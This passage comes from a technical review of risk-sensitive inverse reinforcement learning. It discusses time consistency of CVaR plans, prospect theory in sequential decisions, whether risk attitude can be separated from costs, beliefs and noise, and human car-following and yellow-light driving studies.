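In the coin example, heads has probability 0.5 and makes up the whole worst half, so q is 1 and α rises from 0.5 to 1. The person is now risk-neutral, compares an average cost of 3 with a sure cost of 4, and gambles as planned. In general, α rises after bad luck, which makes this person bolder, and falls after good luck. Gagne and Dayan suggest that real people may adjust α incompletely, or more after one kind of luck than the other. After heads, someone whose α moves from 0.5 to anything below 0.75 will take the sure cost instead of gambling as planned.

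There is a second way to carry out the commitment, which requires remembering a benchmark. CVaR has an equivalent formula,

CVaR_α(Z) = min_v { v + E[ max(Z − v, 0) ] / α }

and a person who has fixed the best v at the start can afterwards minimise the average overrun above it. For the plan to gamble, v is 0, and the average overrun after heads is 3 for the gamble and 4 for the sure cost. This is an ordinary risk-neutral problem once the state includes how much of the benchmark the person has used up. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, use an extended state to reduce static CVaR to an ordinary Markov decision process, and give it a time-consistent interpretation.

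A person might also re-apply the same α after the toss and know in advance that they will. Before the toss, this person expects to take the sure cost after heads, so they value the whole situation at 4, not 3. They would accept an extra cost of up to 1 to bind themselves to the gamble. An analyst can compute such a person's choices by working backwards and storing, for each later situation, the whole distribution of costs under the action the person will actually take.

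To tell these planners apart, the analyst has to observe choices both before and after the toss. The table gives the predictions for three choices at α = 0.5. In the first, the person may pay 3.5 to avoid the toss. The second is the choice after heads. In the third, the person may pay 4 to avoid a toss in which heads leads straight to the gamble, with no sure option.

| Planner | Pays 3.5 to avoid the toss | Choice after heads | Pays 4 to avoid a forced gamble |
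|---|---|---|---|
| Commits, or adjusts α fully | no | gamble | no |
| Re-applies α without foresight | no | sure cost | no |
| Re-applies α and foresees it | yes | sure cost | no |
| Nested | yes | sure cost | yes |

Only the third choice distinguishes the last two planners. Both expect to take the sure cost after heads. But when only the gamble is available, the person with foresight sees a 25 per cent chance of a cost of 6 and values it at 3, while the nested planner values it at 6.

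Gagne and Dayan designed a simulated task in which their three variants also behave differently. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid. It receives a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. Every move may slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. With α = 0.18, the committed agent heads right from every square, including those just above the drop. The fixed agent sets out to the right but turns back if it slips to a lower row. The nested agent heads left from the first square.

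The committed agent's behaviour near the drop depends on where it started. An agent that started on the bottom row with the same α would head left. For an agent that slipped there, those squares already belong to the bad tail of its original plan, and continuing right improves the average outcome in that tail.

When α is much higher or lower, the three agents behave more alike. At α = 1 they all minimise expected cost, and as α approaches zero they all guard against the worst case. Only moderately risk-averse people will therefore show through their choices which kind of planner they are. The task must also have enough stages. The two-step choice task Gagne and Dayan used with people was too simple, and all three variants fitted its data equally well.

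### Why prospect theory breaks dynamic programming

Dynamic programming, the standard method for finding the best actions in a sequence, works backwards and gives each later situation a single value. This works only if the best choice in a later situation does not depend on how likely that situation was or on what would have happened otherwise. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel argue in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming* that relying on this method restricts how risk can enter the model.

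Expected utility meets the condition if the state records costs so far, because the probability of reaching a situation multiplies the value of both options there and so cancels when they are compared. Decision weights do not cancel. Suppose a person has Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, and heads now offers a choice between a sure loss of 16 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. Before the toss, planning to accept the sure loss means a 50 per cent chance of losing 16, which is equivalent to a certain loss of 6.5. Planning to gamble means a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, which is equivalent to a certain loss of 8.3, so the person plans to accept the sure loss. After heads, the person gambles instead, because the gamble is now equivalent to a certain loss of 13.4, which is less than 16.

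Halving both probabilities changes their relative weight. A 10 per cent chance gets 0.170 times the weight of certainty, but a 5 per cent chance gets 0.245 times the weight of a 50 per cent chance. This person plans to be careful and then gambles, which is the opposite of the reversal under CVaR.

The cumulative form ranks each outcome against those on all branches, so a change in the cost of tails can also alter the weights on what follows heads. The reference point may also move. If the person treats the 16 as already lost after heads, the gamble becomes a 90 per cent chance of gaining 16 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 84. With the same parameters, the possible gain contributes 8.2 and the possible loss −18.9, so the person now takes the sure cost. The predicted choice after heads depends on when the person updates the reference point, which the theory of single gambles doesn't specify.

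An analyst can restore dynamic programming by applying the distortions afresh at each stage. Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, built a general framework for this, with one-step "risk maps" that cover models from both behavioural economics and finance. Applying the value function to surprises works in the same way. In the example, a person who first replaces the choice after heads with its sure equivalent of 13.4 will plan to gamble and then do so. Applying prospect theory to the total predicts a different plan, so the two are different theories. Gagne and Dayan remark that prospect theory has strong support for single decisions, but that its sequential form still needs theoretical and experimental work.

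### What the assumption does to a fitted α

Suppose an analyst using CVaR sees someone gamble after heads in the original example, where the sure cost is 4. If the person committed to a plan before the toss, the gamble's CVaR was 1.5/α, which is below 4 only when α is above 0.375. If the person used a nested measure, the gamble's CVaR after heads was 3/α, so α must be at least 0.75. α must also be at least 0.75 if the person re-applies it, with or without foresight.

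At α = 0.375, people may act as though bad outcomes were up to 2.7 times as likely as they are, while at α = 0.75 the limit is 1.3 times. If a person actually committed to a plan with α = 0.5, an analyst who assumes nesting will conclude that they are close to risk-neutral.

The gap widens as the situation becomes rarer. If heads had probability p instead of one half, a committed person's threshold would be 0.75p, while the nested threshold would stay at 0.75. With p = 0.1, the nested threshold is ten times as large. Rare and dangerous situations are also where analysts most want to know a person's risk attitude.

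A committed person causes a further problem for methods that predict actions from the current state. With no coin toss beforehand, a committed person with α = 0.5 chooses the sure cost of 4 over the gamble, but after heads they choose the gamble. If the state does not record how the person got there, the analyst sees different choices in the same state and will probably attribute them to noise, which lowers the fitted consistency parameter β. Adding the benchmark or the current α to the state would solve this in principle, but neither is visible in a recording.

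Entropic risk avoids this difficulty because someone who gambles after heads has λ below 0.24 whether they committed to a plan, re-applied the measure or worked backwards. An analyst with no evidence about how people plan could therefore reasonably prefer it, although its steep response to large stakes remains a drawback.

### Should a model of people be time consistent?

The case for consistency starts with the argument that inconsistency is irrational. Iancu and colleagues call time inconsistency "a staple of irrational behavior", and the coin example shows how it can harm the person. Before the toss, someone who re-applies α = 0.5 would see a binding promise to gamble as an improvement, but after heads would pay to escape it.

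There is also a practical case, because IRL has to solve the person's decision problem many times and nested measures allow dynamic programming. The recursion of Singh and colleagues is nested, and Cheng and colleagues assume that the person minimises

V(x) = C(x) + r min_a ρ( V(X′) )

where C(x) is the cost of the current state x, r is the discount factor and X′ is the uncertain next state after action a. The best action then depends on the current state alone, and no plan that takes account of history or mixes actions at random can do better. They defend the discounted, endless horizon as an approximation to people who string together short-term choices because they cannot work through every distant outcome. That is an argument about how people think, but it supports short horizons more than it supports nesting. Computation does not single out nesting either, since Bäuerle and Ott's extended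 state makes static CVaR solvable too.

A descriptive model, however, has to reproduce people's inconsistencies if they have them. Psychologists already accept that people reverse their plans over time in hyperbolic discounting, where they put too much weight on immediate rewards and go back on their resolutions. For risk, Gagne and Dayan cite evidence that people take larger risks after a loss only while the loss is unrealized, and they expect people to abandon earlier commitments when past outcomes seem irreversible. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review that covers models of animal and human behaviour, lists only the precommitted and nested forms of sequential CVaR, so a researcher who chose from that list would rule out plan reversals before looking at any data.

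Knowing that someone is time consistent also does little to predict their choices. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the principle that later stages should not change the plan "rather vague", because it does not specify which criterion applies at each later stage. For a broad class of risk measures, Shapiro and Li construct later measures that make any plan time consistent, provided no other plan uniformly beats it. The committed person and the nested planner both keep to their plans, yet they make opposite choices after heads in the coin example.

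Ruszczyński's theorem does not exclude the committed person, because it concerns rules that evaluate every sequence of costs in the same way at a given stage, and the committed person's later α depends on what the other outcomes would have cost. If tails costs 5 instead of nothing, the CVaR becomes 5.5 for the plan to gamble and 5 for the plan to accept the sure cost, so the person switches to the sure cost after heads, even though the cost of tails can no longer occur. Some people may well think this way, for instance by comparing their position with how things might have gone, but it is a strong assumption about a driver reacting in traffic.

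It therefore seems better for IRL to estimate how people revise their plans than to assume how they do. The simplest way would be to add a parameter for how far α moves towards its adjusted level after each event, from 0 for someone who re-applies the same α to 1 for someone who commits to the original plan. The data would have to include choices made before and after the uncertainty resolves. Gagne and Dayan suggest an experiment of this kind for their grid, in which people can buy insurance against unlucky slips at the start and the experimenter compares what they pay with the risks they later take.

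## Can the data separate risk attitude from costs, beliefs and noise?

A driver who leaves a gap of 2.2 car lengths may be cautious, mistaken about how likely the leader is to brake, or unusually worried about getting too close. In the earlier example, the ideal gap is 4 if the leader brakes and 1 if it does not, and the cost is the squared distance from the ideal. A gap of 2.2 then implies a weight of 0.4 on braking, which any of the three explanations could produce. A parameter is identifiable if no other value would produce the same choices in all the situations the analyst can observe. More observations of the same situation cannot make a parameter identifiable, because the competing explanations predict them equally well.

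### Four drivers who leave the same gap

At least four kinds of driver would choose a gap of 2.2:

- A misinformed driver is risk-neutral but believes that the leader brakes 40 per cent of the time.
- An ambiguity-averse driver thinks the probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4 and guards against the worst case.
- A CVaR driver knows that the leader brakes 20 per cent of the time and uses α = 0.5, which allows the weight on braking to double.
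- A worried driver also knows that the leader brakes 20 per cent of the time and is risk-neutral, but considers a wrong gap 2.67 times as costly when the leader brakes.

The analyst can tell them apart by changing the situation. One way is to add the fixed cost of 10 from the earlier example, which the driver incurs whenever the leader does not brake. Another is to tell the driver credibly that the leader now brakes half the time.

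| Driver | Original gap | Gap with the fixed cost | Gap when braking has a known 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Ambiguity-averse | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| CVaR | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Worried | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The fixed cost does not depend on the gap, so the two risk-neutral drivers ignore it. The other two now choose a gap that depends on the lowest weight on braking that their envelopes allow. Only the known odds separate the misinformed driver from the worried one. Neither change alone distinguishes all four drivers.

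An analyst who only wants to predict how the same driver will follow the same leader can use any of the four explanations. Economists usually also want to predict what people will choose when conditions change. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market, where very high taxes on new cars had hardly varied. The economists estimated buyers' preferences under those taxes and then computed what would happen if the taxes fell. Such a forecast can be wrong even when the model fits every recorded choice. Rawat and Rust note that econometrics and IRL share this problem, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Their article is a survey with no experiment of its own. The models it covers assume that people maximise expected reward, so the problem exists even before the analyst adds a risk measure.

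### Costs and the risk envelope

The misinformed driver and the worried driver act alike because the choice depends only on each outcome's weight multiplied by its cost. If q is the weight on braking and a wrong gap costs k times as much when the leader brakes, the chosen gap depends only on kq/(1 − q). A gap of 2.2 means this expression equals 2/3. The analyst can explain that gap with q = 0.4 and k = 1, q = 0.2 and k = 2.67, or q = 0.1 and k = 6.

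Singh and colleagues separate outcome weights from cost weights by summing their products. This works if the same features matter in every outcome, as when jerky steering is equally unpleasant whether or not the leader brakes. But if a collision can happen only when the leader brakes, the collision penalty always appears multiplied by the weight on braking, so the data determine only the product of the two.

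Sequences of choices add another ambiguity. Take any function φ of the state, and increase the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Each Q(s, a) then falls by φ(s). Because this amount is the same for every action in s, the best action and the Boltzmann probabilities do not change. The analyst could therefore add a bonus for entering the fast lane to a driver's inferred reward, along with a later penalty that offsets it, and the model would fit the recorded actions equally well.

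Risk-sensitive models also have this ambiguity. A nested coherent measure is translation invariant, so the risk of every action in s again shifts by the same φ(s). In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, the added terms cancel when the surprise is computed, whatever the shape of the value function.

### Beliefs and tastes

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) represents several biases as changes to the equation for the value of a state. Noise replaces the maximum over actions, loss aversion changes the rewards, and pessimism changes the transition probabilities. In terms of costs, the pessimist multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × cost), rescales the results to add up to one, and takes the average using these new probabilities.

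Entropic risk tilts probabilities in the same way but subtracts a penalty for the distortion. As a result, a pessimist with ω = 0.0053 and a person with entropic risk at λ = 0.01 are almost impossible to tell apart. Both treat a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a sure loss of 15.9. For a 50 per cent chance, the equivalent sure loss is 62.9 for the pessimist and 62.0 for the other person, so they would choose differently only if the alternative were a sure loss between these two figures. Yet the first model describes a mistaken belief that better information could correct, while the second describes a preference.

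### Noise and curvature

Different curvatures of the value function can fit the same choices if the consistency parameter β also changes. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a sure $100 and an 80 per cent chance of $130, and takes the $100 70 per cent of the time. With the value function x^ζ, an exponent of 0.3 and β = 1.58 fit this exactly, but so do an exponent of 0.8 and β = 1.62. The two fits give very different predictions for other gambles. If the choice is between a sure $50 and a 50 per cent chance of $130, the first fit predicts that the person will take the $50 85 per cent of the time, and the second only 6 per cent.

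More gambles would therefore resolve this, provided that β stays the same from one gamble to the next, which it may not. Rawat and Rust cite a model by Matějka and McKay in which the Boltzmann probabilities arise because information takes effort to acquire and people decide how much of it to acquire. β then reflects the effort of paying attention, which could easily be greater in heavy traffic than in a quiet laboratory. Singh and colleagues resolve the trade-off by assumption, fixing β in advance.

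### The reference point

The analyst cannot observe a reference point directly, and a wrong guess distorts the estimate of loss aversion. Suppose someone is indifferent between not gambling and taking an even chance of winning $202 or losing $100. If their value function is linear on each side of the reference point and they do not distort probabilities, a reference point of zero implies that losses count 2.02 times as much as gains.

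If the person had been counting on winning $50, declining the gamble would feel like a loss of $50, while the gamble would offer a gain of $152 or a loss of $150. Indifference would then require losses to count 3.04 times as much as gains. Both explanations fit the same answer. A driver's reference point is even harder to identify, because it might be the usual gap, the planned arrival time or the speed of the next lane.

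### How much a wrong model matters

Chan and colleagues used simulations to measure how much wrong assumptions about a person's biases worsen reward inference. They generated 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each, simulated people with various biases, and computed the probability an exact Bayesian analyst would assign to the true reward among 64 possibilities. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still gave better results than assuming only noise.

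When the analyst knew the bias exactly, every bias except loss aversion made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the bias. In one driving example, rational drivers behave the same way whatever their preferred speed, but short-sighted drivers start to overtake if they like speed and stay in lane if they do not.

Chan and colleagues chose simulation partly because nobody has access to a real person's true reward function. Without it, researchers across the field can check whether a fitted model predicts a person's next action, but not whether it has correctly separated the effects of costs, beliefs and risk attitude.

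### Choosing the questions

If the analyst can set the probabilities and the person knows them, mistaken beliefs cannot explain the person's choices. Cheng and colleagues study whether the person's answers can separate costs from the risk measure in this case, assuming the risk measure is a mixture of CVaRs.

They first show that the answers cannot separate risk attitude from costs if there are only two cost levels, because everyone then chooses the option with the lower probability of the higher cost, whatever their costs and risk aversion. They then prove that with three or more levels, any two different combinations of cost function and risk measure lead to different answers to at least one question.

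For example, suppose a person must choose between a 60 per cent chance of losing 50 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. At α = 0.5, the CVaRs are 50 and 40, so the person chooses the second option. At α = 0.2, they are 50 and 100, so the person chooses the first.

The theorem fixes the lowest cost at 0 and the highest at 1, which is harmless because shifting or rescaling all the costs doesn't change the ranking under a coherent measure. The theorem also requires a limit on how much extra weight the measure can give to the very worst outcomes. Cheng and colleagues prove a similar result for endless sequences, where the unknowns include the discount factor. In their setting, the cost depends only on the state and the learner can change all the transition probabilities, which prevents the analyst from adding a function φ to the rewards undetected. The person must also evaluate the sequence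 with a nested measure.

To use the answers, the learner computes a regret for each candidate, which is the extra risk that the chosen option carries, according to that candidate, compared with the best option. Candidate ℓ then receives a weight proportional to

exp(−k × total regret of ℓ)

The true candidate never accumulates regret, because the person always chooses optimally. Wrong candidates do, and their weights shrink towards zero.

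Cheng and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people. With 36 candidates and three cost levels, it took up to 5,000 rounds to converge when questions were random. It converged much faster when questions were designed to separate the leading candidates, but they acknowledge that a real client will not answer hundreds of questions. A larger k gives confidence sooner but can also favour a wrong candidate. Because the analyst chooses k, the weights depend partly on that choice and are not ordinary probabilities.

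They also prove that, when the costs are known, a single question can tell apart the risk measures in any finite list. Their construction needs as many options as there are candidate measures and more than twice as many loss levels. With 36 candidates, a person would have to choose among 36 gambles over 73 possible losses. So identifiability in theory can depend on questions that no person could sensibly answer.

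### One environment or many

Lazzati and Metelli take the rewards and probabilities as known and ask what behaviour reveals about a utility curve applied to the total reward. Many curves usually fit even a complete record of optimal behaviour in one environment.

Their example with a safe €50 and an even chance of €150 shows why. For any ζ between 0 and 0.63, someone with utility x^ζ takes the safe €50 when they have no money and gambles when they have €1,000. Repeating both choices a thousand times would not narrow this range. If the prize rises to €250, a person with no money takes the safe €50 when ζ is below 0.43 and gambles when it is above, so observing that choice would narrow the range.

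Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility curves that fit the original behaviour can lead to entirely different plans in a new environment, whether it differs in its rewards or in its transition probabilities. Imitation can fail even in the original environment, because a plan that is nearly optimal under one fitting curve can be at least one unit of utility short of optimal under another, on a scale from zero to the number of steps.

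Observing a person in many environments can solve the problem. If the analyst knows all the optimal plans for every possible set of rewards and transition probabilities, only one curve fits, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. This proves that the information exists, but it isn't a practical design because no one can observe a person in every environment.

Lazzati and Metelli's two algorithms allow for the possibility that several utility curves may fit the data. One tests a proposed curve by computing how far the recorded behaviour falls short of the best plan under that curve, and accepts the curve if the shortfalls across all the environments add up to less than a set threshold. The other searches for a single acceptable curve. It raises the utility of totals that the person reaches more often than the model's current best plan would, and lowers the utility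 of the others. Lazzati and Metelli ran the search on simulated data and on answers from 15 members of their laboratory. Reporting only the curve that the search finds will make the result look more precise than it is.

### When the reward itself is random

So far each outcome has had a definite cost. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) instead treats the reward for an action as random and estimates its whole distribution. Standard methods match only average returns, so they cannot distinguish two reward distributions with the same mean.

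They compare the distributions of total reward under the recorded behaviour and under the learner's policy. The recorded behaviour dominates if, for every threshold z, it is no more likely than the policy to end up at or below z. The reward estimate moves to reduce violations of this condition, which they measure by

∫ max(0, F_E(z) − F_π(z)) dz

where F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the probabilities that the total is at most z under the recorded behaviour and the policy.

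Random rewards create another confound. For normally distributed costs, entropic risk equals the mean plus λ/2 times the variance. A person with λ = 0.04 who faces a standard deviation of 10 adds 2 to the mean, and so does a person with λ = 0.01 who faces a standard deviation of 20. An analyst who does not know the spread cannot tell which of them is more averse to risk.

Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the risk measure in advance, with CVaR at 0.05 as the default. They say they use risk sensitivity mainly to help the method learn the reward distribution. They tested the method on synthetic problems, neurobehavioural recordings and simulated robots. Because the risk measure is an input, the results cannot show how risk-averse the observed person or animal is, and choosing the wrong measure could distort the estimated spread of rewards.

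### Noisy answers and a list of candidates

The method of Liu and colleagues allows for inconsistent answers. It requires only that the person picks the preferred option more than half the time, by some fixed margin. But it limits the risk measure to a finite list of candidates, because different measures may rank all the available options in the same way. They prove that for any two candidates, some pair of gambles will separate them unless one candidate is a multiple of the other. As two candidates get closer, the upper bound on how well a question can separate them falls with the square of the distance between them, so Liu and colleagues recommend a list of clearly different candidates.

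The method starts with equal probabilities for all candidates. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by 0.55 if the candidate predicted the answer and by 0.45 if it did not, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. These factors come from the learning rate of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues use. Because only the predicted direction matters, the analyst does not need to know β or how strongly the person prefers one option. This avoids the trade-off between noise and curvature, but it also discards any information about preference strength that might be inferred from how often the person makes mistakes.

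Liu and colleagues report that about 100 rounds were enough for a preliminary identification when a simulated person chose the better option 60 per cent of the time. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Each answer that favours the true candidate over a rival multiplies the odds between them by 1.22, so odds of 100 to 1 require a lead of 23 answers. If the person chooses the better option 60 per cent of the time, the true candidate gains a lead of 2 answers for every 10 questions that separate it from the rival, so it needs about 115 such questions. It would need about 29 if the person chose the better option 90 per cent of the time.

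The theoretical guarantee is far weaker. With their 19 candidates, a 1 per cent rate of random exploration and the same 60 per cent accuracy, the constant c in the convergence rate is about 0.000002 per question. The evidence that the method works within a usable number of questions therefore comes from the simulations. These assume that a person can compare two portfolios by reading the losses at many points of each distribution, which might itself cause systematic mistakes.

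Both elicitation studies tested cases where the true risk measure was not among the candidates. Cheng and colleagues simulated a person with a CVaR parameter of 0.24, using candidate values spaced 0.04 apart. Their procedure chose a nearby candidate when the questions were designed but reached no decision when they were random. The mismatch was mild, since 0.24 lies halfway between two candidates, only 0.02 from each.

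In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the simulated person minimised the average cost in the worst 5 per cent of cases, and the method selected the worst 10 per cent. This was the closest CVaR level among the candidates, but it weights bad outcomes by at most 10 times their probability, compared with 20 times for the true measure. In two other tests, the posterior probability of a wrong candidate rose to 1. A posterior compares the candidates with one another, so it can reach certainty even if none of them describes the person well. For example, if someone followed prospect theory's weighting function, which is not among the 19 candidates, the method would still try to select one of the 19.

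The analyst can check the best-fitting model by counting how many answers to new questions it predicts. But if it predicts 60 per cent of them, the errors could come from a wrong model or from a person who answers carelessly.

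## What did the studies of human driving find?

Singh and colleagues used a driving simulator with ten participants to test whether their risk-sensitive model could predict choices that were not used to fit it. The model predicted every participant's distance from the car ahead better than the risk-neutral baseline did, by between 2.6 and 22.0 per cent. It is hard to say how much of this improvement reflects attitudes to risk, because the baseline assumed that participants knew probabilities they had not been told.

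### Following an erratic leader

Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a simulated car. The researchers told them that its driver was erratic and asked them to stay as close behind it as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car carried on as before, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres, how often the lead car chose a new one, and that the choice did not depend on their driving.

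Each participant practised for about a minute, drove for a minute to provide data for fitting, and then drove for another minute to test the predictions. The leader made the same sequence of manoeuvres for everyone. Fitting the risk-sensitive model to each participant meant estimating the weights of six cost features and the limits of the risk envelope. The baseline used the same features, two-stage look-ahead and Boltzmann rule, but it averaged costs over the true probabilities.

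Singh and colleagues divided the test drive into 51 segments of 1.5 seconds and compared the predicted and actual paths in each. Both models give probabilities for several possible paths, so the error in a segment is an average over those paths. The table shows the average percentage improvement over the baseline. A negative number means the baseline did better.

| Participant | Distance | Speed | Lateral position | Lateral speed |
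|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |

The average improvement in distance is 10.6 per cent. Singh and colleagues note that the clearest gains came from participants 2, 5, 6 and 9, who were more averse to risk or ambiguity. But they inferred that aversion from the same model. The further a fitted envelope lies from the true probabilities, the more its predictions can differ from the baseline's, so we should expect some link between inferred aversion and improvement.

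The results for lateral position are more surprising, because the average improvement is 11.0 per cent, slightly more than for distance. Singh and colleagues expected little improvement there, since the danger came mainly from the leader's changes of speed, and they describe the two models as comparable, with errors of only 0.19 to 0.42 metres. For Participant 4, whom they classify as risk-neutral, the improvement is 12.0 per cent in lateral position and almost zero in distance.

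Part of the gain may therefore come from flexibility that has little to do with fear of a crash. The baseline cannot make its predictions more definite by scaling up the costs, because the cost weights add up to one and β is fixed. An envelope can make predictions more definite by concentrating on one manoeuvre. If different manoeuvres favour different responses, averaging over all of them makes the responses look about equally good, while putting most of the weight on one manoeuvre makes a single response stand out.

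### Three drivers

Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average, and Singh and colleagues call this driver highly risk-averse. The fitted envelope included braking probabilities of roughly 0.5 to 0.85, compared with a true probability of 0.3, and only a narrow range of low probabilities for acceleration.

The risk-sensitive model did best when the cars were close. At one point, when the gap had fallen below four car lengths, it gave a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed. The baseline spread its probability over many paths, and those it rated most likely would have brought the cars even closer together. In four other segments, the baseline did clearly better. The risk-sensitive model predicted too little acceleration in one, braking too early in two, and too little braking in the last. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting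 and note that the cars were five or six lengths apart each time, so little was at stake.

Participant 5 had almost the opposite envelope, with very low probabilities for the leader braking and a wide range for it accelerating. The model's predictions of this driver's distance were 13.3 per cent better than the baseline's, mainly because it predicted several occasions when the driver braked early. Singh and colleagues explain the early braking as a response to uncertainty about the leader's acceleration. This explanation is difficult to follow, because a driver who hardly expects the leader to brake, and who is guarding against it pulling away, has reason to move closer. The model may therefore predict this driver's behaviour well without describing why they brake.

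Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths, and the two models predicted the distance about equally well. The fitted envelope was small and did not favour any manoeuvre, roughly as expected for a risk-neutral driver who had learned the odds.

### Could different costs explain the caution?

Singh and colleagues argue that changing the costs alone cannot account for their results. They compare the weights that the two models gave to the four features that matter most for following distance:

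| Feature | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, baseline | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer than 2.5 m | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Further than 2.5 m | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Difference in speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Changes in acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

For participant 2, the cost weights are nearly the same in both models, but the risk-sensitive model predicts 22 per cent better, so the improvement must come from the risk envelope. For participant 5, both the cost weights and the risk envelope differ between the models.

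The comparison covers only the cost functions that these features can express. Both distance features are zero at 2.5 metres, where the cars are almost touching, and rise on either side. The baseline therefore cannot represent a driver who simply likes a gap of several car lengths, which is the most obvious risk-neutral explanation for hanging back. The features follow the instructions, since the researchers had asked everyone to stay close, but people may bring their ordinary driving habits into a simulator. A feature with an adjustable preferred gap would have tested this.

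The fitted costs also don't penalise crashes heavily. With participant 2's weights in the risk-sensitive model, the cost per time step is about 0.37 for driving six car lengths behind the leader, but only 0.17 for overlapping with it by 2.5 metres. A driver who stays so far back rarely gets close enough for the closeness penalty to matter, so the data provide little information about its weight.

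The envelope can therefore reflect a driver's beliefs about the leader. For a driver 25 metres behind, a braking leader reduces the cost of distance, although it adds some cost for the difference in speed. Someone who puts a high weight on the leader braking and a low one on it accelerating may expect the gap to close by itself, and so see no need to speed up. Their driving would look careful even without any aversion to risk.

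### The missing baseline

A fairer comparison would give the risk-neutral driver a fitted belief about the probability of each manoeuvre instead of the true odds, which would add three free parameters to the baseline. Singh and colleagues do not report such a model in their results, discussion or appendices. They acknowledge that the task may involve ambiguity or, after the training phase, risk.

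For participant 2, a fitted belief could account for much of the improvement. An envelope that allows a probability of braking up to 0.85 leads to much the same choice as a plain belief of 0.85, unless some manoeuvre other than braking is the worst outcome. The lower end of the participant's range, 0.5, is also evidence against a pure risk attitude. CVaR at any level, and every mixture of CVaRs, has an envelope that includes the true probabilities. Someone who knew the odds and had α = 0.35 would allow up to 0.85 for braking, but would also allow the true value of 0.3. The participant's range excludes 0.3, which implies a mistaken belief unless the fit put the lower end in the wrong place.

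Some evidence points the other way. The leader chose about 40 manoeuvres in the training minute, and about 12 of them would be expected to be braking, so a careful observer could have learned that the probability of braking was well below 0.5. All ten people also saw the same sequence, so the differences between their envelopes cannot come from different leaders. But people may not count manoeuvres while steering, and they were presumably still forming their impressions while the analyst collected the data for the fit.

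The study therefore gives good evidence that people do not drive as if they minimised these particular costs under the true odds, but much weaker evidence that a set of probabilities describes them better than a single wrong one. Singh and colleagues published their data and code, so another researcher could make that comparison without recruiting anyone.

### The earlier joystick game

Majumdar and colleagues had run a simpler version with ten people a year earlier. Participants used a joystick to steer a car behind a leader that chose one of five speed settings every two seconds. One bar on the screen counted down to each change, and another showed a score that depended on the gap between the cars. The researchers warned participants of "significant penalties" for passing the leader. The model covered only the next speed change, and the researchers recovered the envelope by pruning.

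The timer led cautious participants to drop back just before each change and close the gap again once they had seen it. Majumdar and colleagues expect that without the timer these participants would have kept a large, constant gap, and the analyst would have learned less about how they prepared.

At each change, the leader had a probability of only 0.025 of speeding up and the same probability of slowing sharply. There were 30 changes a minute, so a given minute had a 47 per cent chance of containing no sharp slowdown. Nobody could have learned from this experience whether the true figure was 2 or 10 per cent. The baseline nevertheless used the exact value, and the most cautious participant's envelope lay almost entirely among high probabilities of slowing down. The doubt about participants' beliefs is therefore even greater here than in the later study.

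The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap better than the baseline for eight of the ten participants. The largest improvement was 32 per cent, for participant 10, whose error fell from 5.7 to 3.9. For participant 9, the error more than doubled, from 5.6 to 11.6, because the inferred envelope covered almost every possible distribution and the model predicted extreme caution. This increase offset nearly all the gains, so the average error was 5.85 for the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 for the baseline.

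Pruning can fail in this way when the recorded actions are not informative enough. The later study fitted the envelope by maximum likelihood and had no comparable outlier. The car, the odds and the look-ahead had also changed, so the new fitting method may not fully explain the difference.

Even for the most cautious participant, the risk-sensitive model predicted too small a gap. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this person may have overestimated how much the leader would slow down, having rarely seen it happen. The remaining error would then come from a mistaken belief, a kind of explanation their baseline did not allow.

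### Stopping at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues told participants the odds, which removed some of the uncertainty about what they believed. In their driving study, an online survey, 30 people in the United States imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket if the light turned red, or stop and pay a fine for returning the car late.

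The chance of a red light was either 5 or 95 per cent. Participants were told the percentage, how many of the previous 380 cars had met a red light, or only that the light would turn red "with some probability". They answered with an eight-second limit and then again without one. Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was 5 per cent and accelerating had the higher expected reward.

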